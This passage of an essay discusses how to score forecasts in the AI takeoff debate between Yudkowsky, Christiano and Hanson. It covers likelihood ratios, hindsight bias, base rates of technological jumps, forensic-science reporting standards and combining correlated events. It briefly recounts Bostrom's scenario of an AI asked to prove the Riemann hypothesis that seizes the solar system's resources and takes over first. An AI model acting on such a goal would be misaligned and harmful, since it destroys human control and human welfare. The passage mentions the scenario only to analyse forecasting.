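Wallsten and Budescu's finding that individuals are consistent suggests narrowing the range by looking for places where the same speaker used both a phrase and a number. Yudkowsky's "would not be surprised at all", for example, came shortly before his 16% for the Olympiad. If he used that phrase about another event, something near 16% would be a better guess than the average from a survey. This is only one pair, though, and he got the number by doubling somebody else's forecast. Christiano said in 2021 that he would be "surprised" by a gold medal within three years, and put the chance for 2024 at about 2%. But nobody has found a number to go with his "could be well before", so the full range from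 20% to 80% is about the best available estimate.

### Asking the people who held the view

Someone could ask Yudkowsky and Christiano what probabilities they would have given. This works best before the outcome is known, when it can't bias their answers. Christiano, for example, estimated before the 2025 Olympiad what he would have said in 2022 about a later deadline.

People's memories of their own estimates are much less reliable once they know the outcome. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Unlike the students, both sides of the takeoff debate have reputations at stake.

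A dramatic result also changes what people think about related questions. Mowshowitz quotes a report that real-money markets put the chance of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 at over 50% after the Riemann proof, up from 5% one week before it. He thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction. Anyone asked today what they believed in 2021 about AI and mathematics has to set aside a shift like this, as well as five years of ordinary news.

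Another danger is mistaking a warning sign for a prediction. In his comment on the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Kai Williams traces part of the hypothesis's symbolic importance to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that is asked to prove it and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Calling a proof a warning sign is a claim about the probability of danger given a proof, but a Bayes point requires the probability of a proof given a view of takeoff. Somebody could believe that a proof would be alarming and still have thought it very unlikely to come in time to serve as a warning, as in Bostrom's story, where the AI takes over before it proves the hypothesis.

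Yudkowsky's comment does help with a different concern, that people are picking out the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. Skeptics can reasonably suspect this when AI solves many famous problems, but Yudkowsky argued that the suspicion does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had singled it out beforehand. He is right as far as the takeoff debate is concerned, since he and Christiano had discussed the hypothesis by name in 2021.

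### Asking judges from both camps

If the proponents will not answer, or nobody trusts their memories, several other people can estimate what someone holding each view would have said on the chosen date. These judges should come from both camps, and a scorer should report every judge's estimates as well as the average.

Judges are often bad at reconstructing probabilities that a camp never stated. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, observed during the 2021 discussions that neither side could use the other's model. He said his own side couldn't apply gradualism without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs. If gradualists tried to apply Yudkowsky's idea that one undiscovered insight might change everything, they would also have to believe in many technology startups that later disappointed.

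Some of their guesses about each other can be checked:

| Question | What the opponent guessed | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI prove the Riemann hypothesis before 7% growth? | Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky was above 90% | 40–65% at most |
| Could GPT-3, after five person-years of engineering, improve itself without limit? | Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would say no | Yes, but extremely slowly, perhaps over billions of years |
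| Will anyone spend $10 trillion on training one model? | Yudkowsky thought it might be 20 times likelier on Christiano's view | Christiano did not expect it until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI |

In all three cases, the guess made the opponent's view more extreme than it was. If this is typical, reconstructions by opponents will tend to exaggerate likelihood ratios. On the first question alone, the guess of 90% was 0.5 to 1.2 bits too high. Three cases are too few to estimate the size of the bias, but a scorer can measure it by including questions with stated probabilities and checking how far each judge's guesses are from them.

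If possible, judges should also not know the outcome. This is no longer realistic for the Riemann hypothesis, at least with human judges who follow AI. It is easier for obscure events, such as whether a benchmark score passed a threshold in 2023. A language model trained only on text from before the event could also serve as a judge, although its account of each view would need the same checks as a person's.

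Even a judge who does not know the outcome can guess it from the question. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later identified its largest error as not treating the question itself as evidence that somebody might already have found a proof. A forecaster is right to use that hint, but it would bias a reconstruction of a view from 2021, because people mostly ask about events that have happened.

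The remedy is to mix in similar events that have not happened. Here, the list could include an AI-assisted proof about P versus NP before a four-year doubling, a year of 10% growth, and a $10 trillion training run. The judges should see the list in random order, with the date in every question. If they still assign much higher probabilities to events that happened than to equally difficult events that did not, hindsight has probably affected their answers.

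### Base rates from the history of technology

A base rate is the frequency of some kind of event in a group of similar cases. Estimating one doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on either camp's cooperation, but someone has to choose the group. The most thorough attempt to estimate a base rate for sudden technological progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020.

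The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, found historical data on related measures, and calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate had happened at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but took five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". A jump was "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

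| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 (32%) |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. The study found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. It also found none from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that drew attention to modern neural networks, but it had only two earlier years of data for that comparison.

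AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats figures such as the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. The counts also depend on judgment. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, writes that she decided which jumps were robust. She also writes that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth was already accelerating toward a limit.

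*A prior for technological discontinuities* took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, to avoid picking likely cases, and judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article. Twelve, or 24%, seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test leaves four, or 8%. Someone familiar with AI Impacts' procedure replied that a third might be too low. AI Impacts had examined eight of the 50 technologies, and three had passed. But some categories on the list, such as robotics, are so broad that they would probably contain at least one jump even if jumps were rare.

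These are frequencies over the whole history of a technology, but a forecast needs a rate per year. AI Impacts found 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. The Wikipedia survey started from a similar rate, then adjusted it for AI to a 30% chance that such a jump ever happens and, if it does, a 2% chance each year. That gives 0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 5.5% per decade. The adjustment was admittedly a guess, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two figures.

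One camp also accepts base rates more readily than the other. In 2021 the AI researcher Rohin Shah started from about a 5% chance of a sudden jump to powerful AI, because most technologies do not jump, and saw little reason to move far from it. He compared this to giving less than a 10% chance that a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton in her house. We can make that estimate without knowing anything about Alice, and should change it if we learn that she runs a haunted house. Rob Bensinger, on Yudkowsky's side, answered that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans. He thought using the average for all technologies was like standing in a bookstore and worrying that most stores do not sell books. The 5% is therefore a reasonable reconstruction of a gradualist's belief, but attributing it to the discontinuity view would be a serious mistake, because that view's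 main claim is that AI belongs in a different group from most technologies.

The base rates are nearly useless for the Riemann hypothesis. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* separates jumps in an existing trend from cases in which a measure first rises above zero, which must happen once for every measure that starts there. A proof is a case of the second kind. Such a case can follow gradual progress, as in Grace's account of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. They then crossed it about four times as fast as the best ships. Mathematical ability could likewise improve steadily for years before suddenly producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

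### A simple model

The last resort is to build a small model and average over the unknown values. This makes every guess visible, but the person choosing the guesses already knows the outcome, and an average of invented numbers can look more precise than it is.

For the gradualist view, the model can start from Christiano's forecast about 7% growth. The missing piece is how much later a four-year doubling would be complete. Call this delay *L*. Suppose that the gap between the date of the proof and the date of 7% growth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* years. The probability that the proof comes before the doubling is then

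P = Φ(*z* + *L*/*s*)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and *z* is the value for which Φ(*z*) equals the probability of a proof before 7% growth. A longer delay gives the proof more time to come first. The starting probability is either Christiano's one in three or the 20% at the bottom of the adjusted range. The delays and standard deviations are invented.

| Chance of a proof before 7% growth | Standard deviation | Doubling 2 years later | 4 years later | 8 years later |
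|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5 years | 49% | 64% | 88% |
| 33% | 10 years | 41% | 49% | 64% |
| 20% | 5 years | 33% | 48% | 78% |
| 20% | 10 years | 26% | 33% | 48% |

A prior over the parameters is a set of weights for these 12 cases. Equal weights give an average of 52%. Someone who expects growth to accelerate slowly after reaching 7% should give more weight to the right-hand column. Christiano's later remark that such a proof would not surprise him much is a reason to prefer the higher starting probability.

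### Illustrative ranges for the Riemann proof

The gradualist figure should have a much wider range than Yudkowsky's 40–65%, from about 25% to 90%, because it relies on a model with two invented inputs, whereas his came from his own numbers and one short argument.

Many people who cite the proof have a different event in mind, that it came as early as 2026. In 2021 this would have seemed very unlikely on either view. Christiano gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at an Olympiad by 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis is far harder, so 0.2–2% seems generous. For Yudkowsky, we can multiply his 40%, which was conditional on the world ending in about five years, by the chance of that. He did not state that chance, but values between 2.5% and 10% give 1–4%.

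| Event, judged from late 2021 | Gradualist view (illustrative) | Discontinuity view (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted proof before the first four-year doubling | 25–90% | 40–65% |
| AI-assisted proof by the end of 2026 | 0.2–2% | 1–4% |

Forecasts made much closer to the event help check the second row. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus users were predicting the 2040s as recently as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. According to Kai Williams, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A reconstruction in which either camp confidently expected the proof by 2026 would therefore be hard to believe.

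The ranges in the first row overlap heavily and have nearly equal midpoints, so the proof could favor either view. The second row leans toward the discontinuity view, but mainly because Yudkowsky took very early dates for powerful AI more seriously. A gradualist who expected powerful AI just as early might have given the same probability, so any points from that row are mostly for timelines.

A scorer who wants to use the proof should therefore go back to the 7% growth version, because both men gave numbers for it. Switching to the more famous four-year doubling threshold only adds guesswork.

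## Showing how much of a ratio is guesswork

For an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the first four-year doubling, the illustrative ranges were 40–65% on the discontinuity view and 25–90% on the gradualist view. The ratio is lowest when the first number is as low as possible and the second as high as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

lowest ratio = 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, or −1.17 bits

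highest ratio = 0.65/0.25 = 2.6, or +1.38 bits

The proof could therefore provide more than one bit of evidence for either side. Someone who gave the discontinuity view a 30% chance beforehand, and the gradualist view 70%, could end up giving the discontinuity view anywhere from 16% to 53%. Nobody knows how much the proof matters, but dividing the midpoints of the two ranges gives 0.91, which looks like a finding that it hardly matters.

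### Why the smaller probability matters most

The gradualist range covers a factor of 3.6, or 1.85 bits, and Yudkowsky's covers a factor of about 1.6, or 0.70 bits. Together they add up to 2.55 bits, the width of the ratio's range from −1.17 to +1.38 bits. Better information about the gradualist number would therefore help far more than better information about Yudkowsky's.

The widths depend on factors, not percentage points, so an error of a few points changes the ratio most when the probability is small. Suppose an event has a probability of 40% under one view and 4% under its rival. If the event happens, the ratio is 10, or 3.3 bits. If the rival's true figure was 1%, the ratio is 40, or 5.3 bits, so mistaking 1% for 4% changes the result by two bits. The same three-point error in the larger number, 43% instead of 40%, changes it by only 0.1 bits.

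Whether the small probability is 1% or 4% matters much less if the event does not happen, because the ratio then depends on 99% or 96%, which differ by 0.04 bits. But people rarely cite non-events in the takeoff debate. They cite events that seem to have surprised somebody, and the points awarded for those depend mostly on how small the surprised side's probability was. People also find that probability the hardest to guess, since few of us have a clear sense of the difference between 1% and 4%.

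### The Cyc prediction

During his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future*, a post about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He wrote that without stated probabilities and a rival forecast of the same items, we have to guess both. His own disagreement with Yudkowsky about Cyc has the same problem.

Cyc is a database of common-sense facts that a team led by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat entered by hand. To record that Bob is an engineer, the team links an entry for Bob to one for engineers, and a program draws conclusions from many such links. Lenat had previously built Eurisko, a self-improving program that Yudkowsky admired. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI learns slowly because it knows so little, so people should write down knowledge for it until it can read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. Cyc's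 facts are more structured than ordinary prose and easier for a program to parse, so he expected AI that could use Cyc to be feasible "well before" AI that could use random human writing.

Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would keep little more than some simple mathematics. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

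Large language models learned from ordinary writing and did not need Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, calls Yudkowsky "obviously right" on this point. It compares the two men's views by how much events would have surprised someone who held each one. This is a likelihood ratio without numbers, because the less probable an event is under a view, the more it should surprise someone who holds that view.

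We can define the event as AI making serious use of ordinary writing before any AI makes comparable use of Cyc. Neither man gave this a probability. Hanson's "well before" suggests a low one, but he also wrote that other designs might well work better than Cyc, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to develop first. A range of 5–30% seems fair. Yudkowsky's contempt for Cyc suggests a higher number, but he did not say that AI would learn from ordinary writing instead. His complaints that Cyc could not sense or act, and that repeating English statements is not knowledge, could equally have led someone to dismiss a program trained only on text. He might have expected neither approach to work before takeoff, so an illustrative range for his view is 30–60%.

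The ratio then runs from 0.3/0.3 = 1 to 0.6/0.05 = 12, or from 0 to 3.6 bits. The range of Hanson's number accounts for 2.6 of those bits.

The direction of this evidence is better supported than its size. The event could favor Hanson only if his view made it more probable than Yudkowsky's did, but Hanson had predicted the opposite order and Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. However, we can't tell from either man's remarks whether the ratio is 2 or 10. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack M. Davis thought that language models had pretty clearly falsified Hanson's prediction, but warned that judging afterwards which view was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record.

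The range of 1 to 12 applies if the two guesses can be wrong in opposite directions. If they shared a single source of error, the range would be narrower. For example, a loose standard for "serious use" of writing might push both probabilities to the top of their ranges, giving 0.6/0.3 = 2, while a strict standard might push both to the bottom, giving 0.3/0.05 = 6. The ratio would then always favor Yudkowsky. But the wider range is safer here because the two main doubts are unrelated. One is whether Yudkowsky expected any AI to learn from text before takeoff, and the other is how firmly Hanson meant what he wrote.

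Even a ratio of 12 would mostly be evidence about how to give knowledge to an AI. Hanson did connect that question to takeoff, because if design matters less than people think, a better design is less likely to cause a sudden takeoff. But language models could support either side. They did not use hand-coded facts, which counts against Lenat's method, yet much of their ability comes from the huge amount of text they were trained on, which fits his belief that a lack of knowledge was the bottleneck. So the ratio between the two views of takeoff is probably much closer to 1.

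### What we can say without exact numbers

Three kinds of conclusion need less than a full pair of probabilities.

The sign of a piece of evidence, meaning which side it favors, depends only on which side gave the event the higher probability. People can often agree on the sign in advance even if they can't agree on numbers, as when Yudkowsky said that a four-year doubling was more likely in Christiano's universe than in his own. We can't simply count signs, though, because one strong piece of evidence can outweigh several weak ones on the other side.

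The likelihood ratio in favor of a view can never exceed 1/P(E | rival), because no probability exceeds 1. Calculating this ceiling requires only the rival's probability. For example, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of a Riemann proof before 7% growth. If the proof comes first, nobody can gain more than a ratio of 3 over him, or 1.6 bits, however confidently they expected it. A lower limit on the rival's probability is enough to set a ceiling. If Hanson's view gave the Cyc outcome at least 5%, no opponent can gain more than a ratio of 20, or 4.3 bits.

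For any likelihood ratio, we can work out which starting odds would lead someone to switch sides. A reader who favored Hanson's approach to building AI at 5 to 1 would switch after the Cyc outcome only if the ratio is above 5, so the uncertainty matters a great deal for them. A reader who favored it at 15 to 1 would still lean toward it at a ratio of 12, and one who already preferred Yudkowsky's approach has no reason to switch at any ratio in the range. Only readers who started between even odds and 12 to 1 for Hanson need a more exact figure.

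The flip point need not be at even odds. Suppose a company puts the probability of an abrupt takeoff at 5% and would prepare for one at 10%. The odds would have to rise from 1:19 to 1:9, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If the evidence has a ratio somewhere between 3 and 30, that estimate is very imprecise, but the company would prepare because the whole range is above 2.1. A range of 1.5 to 2.5 is much narrower but would leave the decision open, because it includes values on both sides of 2.1.

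### Imprecise probability and verbal scales

Statisticians have a formal theory for people who can't settle on a single number. A personal probability is usually defined as a fair price for a bet. If a bet pays $1 when an event happens, someone who considers 12 cents fair gives the event a 12% chance. But people often can't name a fair price with confidence. Lund and Iyer note in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that this difficulty led researchers such as Peter Walley to study imprecise probability. One common version uses two prices for the same bet. The lower probability is the most someone would pay to buy it, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell it. Someone with Hanson's view might pay up to 5 cents for a bet on the Cyc outcome and sell it for 30 cents or more, but refuse to trade at prices in between.

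Someone who gives probabilities as ranges updates by applying Bayes' theorem to every combination of numbers in the ranges, and accepts a conclusion only if all the combinations support it. This is cautious but often leads to no conclusion. The limits of the ranges are also guesses, since nobody can explain why Hanson's upper probability should be 30% and not 33%.

Verbal scales are another way to avoid false precision. In 1995 the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed one for Bayes factors, which extend likelihood ratios to composite hypotheses. They called a Bayes factor of 1 to 3 "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong and anything higher very strong. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes included a different scale in its 2015 guideline for experts who report to courts.

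| Likelihood ratio | Bits | Kass and Raftery | ENFSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the Olympiad bet) | 1.0 | Not worth more than a bare mention | Weak support |
| 12 (the top of the Cyc range) | 3.6 | Positive | Moderate support |
| 50 | 5.6 | Strong | Moderate support |
| 200 | 7.6 | Very strong | Moderately strong support |
| 5,000 | 12.3 | Very strong | Strong support |

The scales help readers keep a sense of proportion. The best-documented award in the takeoff debate falls into the lowest category of evidence on both. But a ratio of 200 is "very strong" on one scale and only "moderately strong" on the other, so the words mean little unless the reader knows which scale the writer used. The words also hide the difference between ratios of 4 and 19, which Kass and Raftery's scale puts in the same category. Lund and Iyer add that a verbal label can't be multiplied by prior odds. ENFSI also warns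 that readers may take "weak support" for one side to mean support for the other.

Neither scale corrects for guesswork. If someone calculates a ratio of 50 from two invented probabilities, calling it "strong" makes the guesswork harder to notice. ENFSI requires experts to assign the ratio before looking up the word, and to report the ratio's order of magnitude along with the word.

### The same dispute in forensic science

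Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether experts should report likelihood ratios that rest partly on judgment. An expert who finds glass on a suspect's jacket, for example, has to estimate how probable that finding would be if the suspect broke the window and how probable it would be otherwise. Published data help but seldom fit the case exactly.

ENFSI's guideline allows experts to fill the gaps from experience or by consulting colleagues, provided they record the basis for each probability and can justify it. They must express each probability as a number between 0 and 1, not a word such as "rare", and should test how much the ratio changes with other plausible numbers. If nobody can formulate an alternative account of events, the experts must say that they are not assessing the value of the findings.

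Under the guideline, experts should also assign probabilities to the possible findings before they examine anything, at least to within a factor of ten, so that hindsight doesn't influence them. If they already know the results, a colleague who hasn't seen them may do the assessment instead. Experts also should not change the question to suit the results. In one of the guideline's examples, someone allegedly kicked in a double-glazed window, and the expert expects to find many glass fragments from both panes on that person's clothes but finds only two, both matching one pane. Switching to the question of whether those two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because the small number of fragments, and the absence of any from the other pane, may count against the accusation.

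Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, objected to the way courts might use such ratios. In Bayesian theory, jurors should multiply their prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, and the theory gives no reason to substitute the expert's. The two can differ because a hypothesis such as "not guilty" covers many possible stories, and its likelihood is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each one is. Jurors who weight the stories differently from the expert can get a different average even if they agree with the expert about how well each story fits the evidence. Similarly, two scorers who agree about every version of gradualism can still disagree about the ratio because they give the versions different weights.

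Lund and Iyer also showed how much a likelihood ratio can depend on modeling choices. They took a textbook example with ten measurements of glass from a broken window and five of glass from a suspect, along with data on 2,269 other glass samples. They calculated the ratio under many statistical models that were consistent with the data. The results varied substantially, even though Lund and Iyer tried only a small part of the possible models. They proposed that experts arrange their assumptions from the loosest to the most restrictive and report the range of ratios under each set. They called this an uncertainty pyramid, because the range narrows as the assumptions become stricter. They argued that experts should do more than list the assumptions behind a single ratio, because the audience also needs to know what ratios other reasonable assumptions would give.

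Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues instead defend reporting a single number in *Reframing the debate* (2016). They argue that a probability already expresses all of a person's uncertainty about an event, so it makes no sense to be uncertain about the probability as well. An expert who does not know how common a feature is in a population should average over the possible frequencies and report the result. They regard a range as an unfinished answer because the court does not know what to do with its two ends, the expert has to choose its width arbitrarily, and ranges from several pieces of evidence are hard to combine. They still want experts to disclose how much data they had.

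If we apply their advice to Cyc and treat every value in each range as equally likely, the averages are 45% for Yudkowsky's view and 17.5% for Hanson's. The ratio is 2.6, or 1.4 bits, which is good enough for someone who has to place a bet. But if we weight the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, the averages fall to about 43% and 14%, and the ratio rises to 3.1, or 1.6 bits. A reader who sees only one of these results can't tell that the weighting was a choice, or that ratios from 1 to 12 were possible.

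Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, replied to Lund and Iyer that nobody proposes to impose the expert's ratio on a jury. The expert explains the ratio, lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jurors accept, reject or adjust the ratio. They agreed that testing other assumptions is good practice, and said that the order of magnitude is usually what matters. They also worried that experts who lack data would take the criticism as permission to stop asking how probable the evidence is under each account. Somebody raised Lund and Iyer's argument in an Australian court case within 11 days of its publication.

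Current forensic practice allows several formats. *Communicating uncertainty*, a guide from the University of Dundee, gives the example of fibers that provide 50 times more support for an activity having happened in the living room than in the bedroom, and a version with a range, "between 10 to 100 times". In *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales permits numerical or descriptive ratios and expects experts to calibrate their judgment, ideally through tests in which the organizers know the right answer and the experts don't know they are being tested.

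Both camps in this dispute want experts to disclose where their numbers came from and how the result changes under other assumptions, and this applies directly to Bayes points. The case for also publishing a range is stronger in the takeoff debate than in court. A glass expert has thousands of measurements and can practice on cases with known answers, whereas someone reconstructing what gradualists would have said in 2021 has a few old conversations. There is also no requirement that anyone cross-examine a blogger who announces a score. Biedermann and colleagues are right that a person needs a single number to make a decision, but readers of a published award, like jurors, need enough information to replace the scorer's number with their own.

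### A format for reporting a ratio

An entry in the ledger should contain:

1. The event, with its exact wording and the date from which the scorer is judging the two views.
2. A number or range for each side, and its source, such as a stated probability or a model.
3. The lowest and highest ratio, in bits as well if the scorer plans to add them up.
4. The award. If the range includes 1, the entry should read "no award".

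| Event | Yudkowsky or his view | Rival | Ratio | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16%, stated | Christiano: 8%, stated | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before 7% growth | 40–65%, stated for a similar event | Christiano: 33%, stated tentatively | 1.2–1.95 | 0.26–0.96 bits to Yudkowsky |
| AI-assisted proof before a four-year doubling | 40–65%, stated for a similar event | Gradualist view: 25–90%, from a model | 0.44–2.6 | No award |
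| AI-assisted proof by the end of 2026 | 1–4%, a stated number times a guess | Gradualist view: 0.2–2%, a guess from a similar event | 0.5–20 | No award |
| AI uses ordinary writing before Cyc | 30–60%, derived from his comments | Hanson: 5–30%, derived from his comments | 1–12 | No award, but leans toward Yudkowsky |

The award in the second row is fragile. If Christiano's tentative "one in three" could have meant 40%, the range would include 1 and there would be no award.

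A scorer who wants a particular result can get it by adjusting the ranges. Lowering the top of Hanson's range from 30% to 25% raises the lowest Cyc ratio to 1.2, which would give Yudkowsky at least 0.26 bits instead of no award. Widening a range can also cancel an unwelcome award. Scorers should set both ranges before calculating the ratio, preferably letting each side choose the range for its own view. They should also follow Lund and Iyer's advice to explain why the values they left out are unreasonable, which is harder than explaining why the chosen ones are plausible.

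The ledger should keep the range next to each "no award", because that entry can mean two things. If the range is 0.9 to 1.1, the event was nearly useless for comparing the two views, and more research will not change that. If the range is 0.5 to 20, as it is for a proof by the end of 2026, the event might be strong evidence, but nobody has good enough numbers to say so.

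## Adding up several events without counting evidence twice

The best-documented award of Bayes points between Yudkowsky and Christiano is one bit, so a serious case for either view of takeoff has to combine several events. We can add the bits from these events only if we score each new event with the probabilities the two sides would have given it after learning how the earlier ones turned out.

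### The chain rule

For three events and a view V, the chain rule of probability is

P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | V) = P(E₁ | V) × P(E₂ | E₁, V) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂, V)

We divide one view's product by the other's to get the likelihood ratio for the whole series. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the bits from each event. If the events are independent under both views, earlier results do not change later probabilities, so we can use the original numbers throughout.

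Forecasts made one at a time follow this rule automatically. A bookmaker who sets odds for Wednesday's game already knows who won on Tuesday. But someone who writes down twenty forecasts on the same day makes each one without knowing how the others will turn out. Many of the numbers in the takeoff debate have this problem because they date from a few months in late 2021. For example, an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 should have made both men expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis sooner, but nobody recorded by how much, so we can't simply add the 0.26–0.96 bits for the proof to the one bit for the medal.

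### Christiano's two batches

Christiano proposed two batches of events in 2021. The first was the five surprising developments, each with a probability of 20% for Yudkowsky and 5% for himself. If none happened, Christiano would gain 1.24 bits. If exactly one happened, Yudkowsky would be about one bit ahead, because that event has a likelihood ratio of 4 in his favor and the four non-events reduce it to 2.01.

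The second batch had eight events, with Yudkowsky at 12% and Christiano at 4%. The table assumes that the events are independent.

| Events that happen | Ratio | Award | Chance of this if Yudkowsky's numbers are right | Chance if Christiano's are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.01 | 1.00 bit to Christiano | 36% | 72% |
| One | 1.63 | 0.71 bits to Yudkowsky | 39% | 24% |
| Two | 5.34 | 2.42 bits to Yudkowsky | 19% | 3.5% |
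| Three or more | 17.5 or more | 4.13 bits or more to Yudkowsky | 6% | 0.3% |

Christiano would win the batch more than a third of the time even if Yudkowsky's numbers were right, and Yudkowsky would win it 28% of the time if Christiano's were right. Christiano can win at most one bit, while Yudkowsky could win four or more, but only in cases that both men consider unlikely.

### Slivers and lumps

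In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky's first reaction was that the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano answered that a rival can't gain much by citing isolated events that Christiano would have given a 10% chance. To gain from them, the rival has to give such events more than 10%, and therefore less to the boring outcomes that make up the other 90%. A rival who says 20% gains one bit when the event happens but loses 0.17 bits each time it doesn't, so six cases where it doesn't happen cancel the gain from one where it does.

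The result soon looked less dramatic. Gwern estimated that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much play as the earlier method, and Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement. DeepMind also published similar work, so it looked less like outsiders had overtaken a leading lab, and DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about learning Atari from so little play.

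Christiano said he would have updated toward Yudkowsky if only one of these three things had turned out his way, so he had to gain something when two or three of them did. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano gave an 80% chance that at least two would go his way and Yudkowsky gave 60%. Christiano gains 0.42 bits if they do, and Yudkowsky gains one bit if they don't. Treating all three as a single event also avoids counting the same evidence three times. One weakness is that Christiano listed the three only after he knew the results. Three weeks earlier, he had been unsure whether DeepMind's similar result was more likely on his own view than on Yudkowsky's.

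Yudkowsky conceded a Bayes point. He added that even jerky progress has to look slow almost all the time, so Christiano would win "soft steady Bayes points in most weeks" and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major jump in any given month is 5% on the discontinuity view and 1% on the gradualist view. Each month without a jump then gives log₂(0.99/0.95), or 0.06 bits, of evidence for the gradualist view. Each month with a jump gives log₂(5), or 2.32 bits, for the discontinuity view, so it takes 39 months without a jump to cancel one with a jump.

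After a year without a jump, the gradualist view leads by 0.71 bits. Even if the discontinuity view is right, such a year has a 54% chance of happening, so a tally taken after twelve months has a 54% chance of favoring the wrong side. If a jump then comes in month 13, the discontinuity view leads by 1.61 bits.

The gradualist view's early lead is justified. A quiet year has an 89% chance on that view and a 54% chance on the other, which gives the gradualist view 0.71 bits of support. It is a mistake to treat a lead in all twelve months as overwhelming evidence, or to count only the jump and ignore the quiet months before it.

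Yudkowsky made a related complaint about skeptics who keep saying that some AI milestone is more than five years away. They are right in most years because the milestone arrives only once, and they may still be saying the same thing two years before it does. On a logarithmic score, they gain very few points for each correct year and can lose them all at once. But this scoring also works against Yudkowsky, because someone who expects rare jumps can claim the many points for a jump only after stating how often jumps should come. That rate determines how many points they lose in each month without one.

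### Events with a common cause

Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of three events a 12% chance, Christiano gives each 4%, and all three happen. If the events are independent, the likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or 4.75 bits. If they are fully correlated, so that the first guarantees the other two, the ratio is 3, or 1.58 bits. After the first event, both men would give the other two a 100% chance, so neither man would earn any points from them.

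Most cases fall in between. Suppose that after the first event, Yudkowsky would give the second a probability of 60% and Christiano would give it 50%. After both events, they would give the third 80% and 75%, respectively. The total ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.07, or about 3.84, which is 1.94 bits. The second and third events together add only about a third of a bit.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from events that don't happen. If Christiano's eight events would either all happen or all not happen, seeing none of them would give a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09, rather than the factor of 2 he expected.

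Dependence between events can also make a later event more informative. Two sides might both give a first breakthrough a 10% chance but disagree about whether it would be a fluke. If one side gives a second breakthrough a 60% chance once the first has happened, and the other gives it 20%, the first event has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the second has a ratio of 3.

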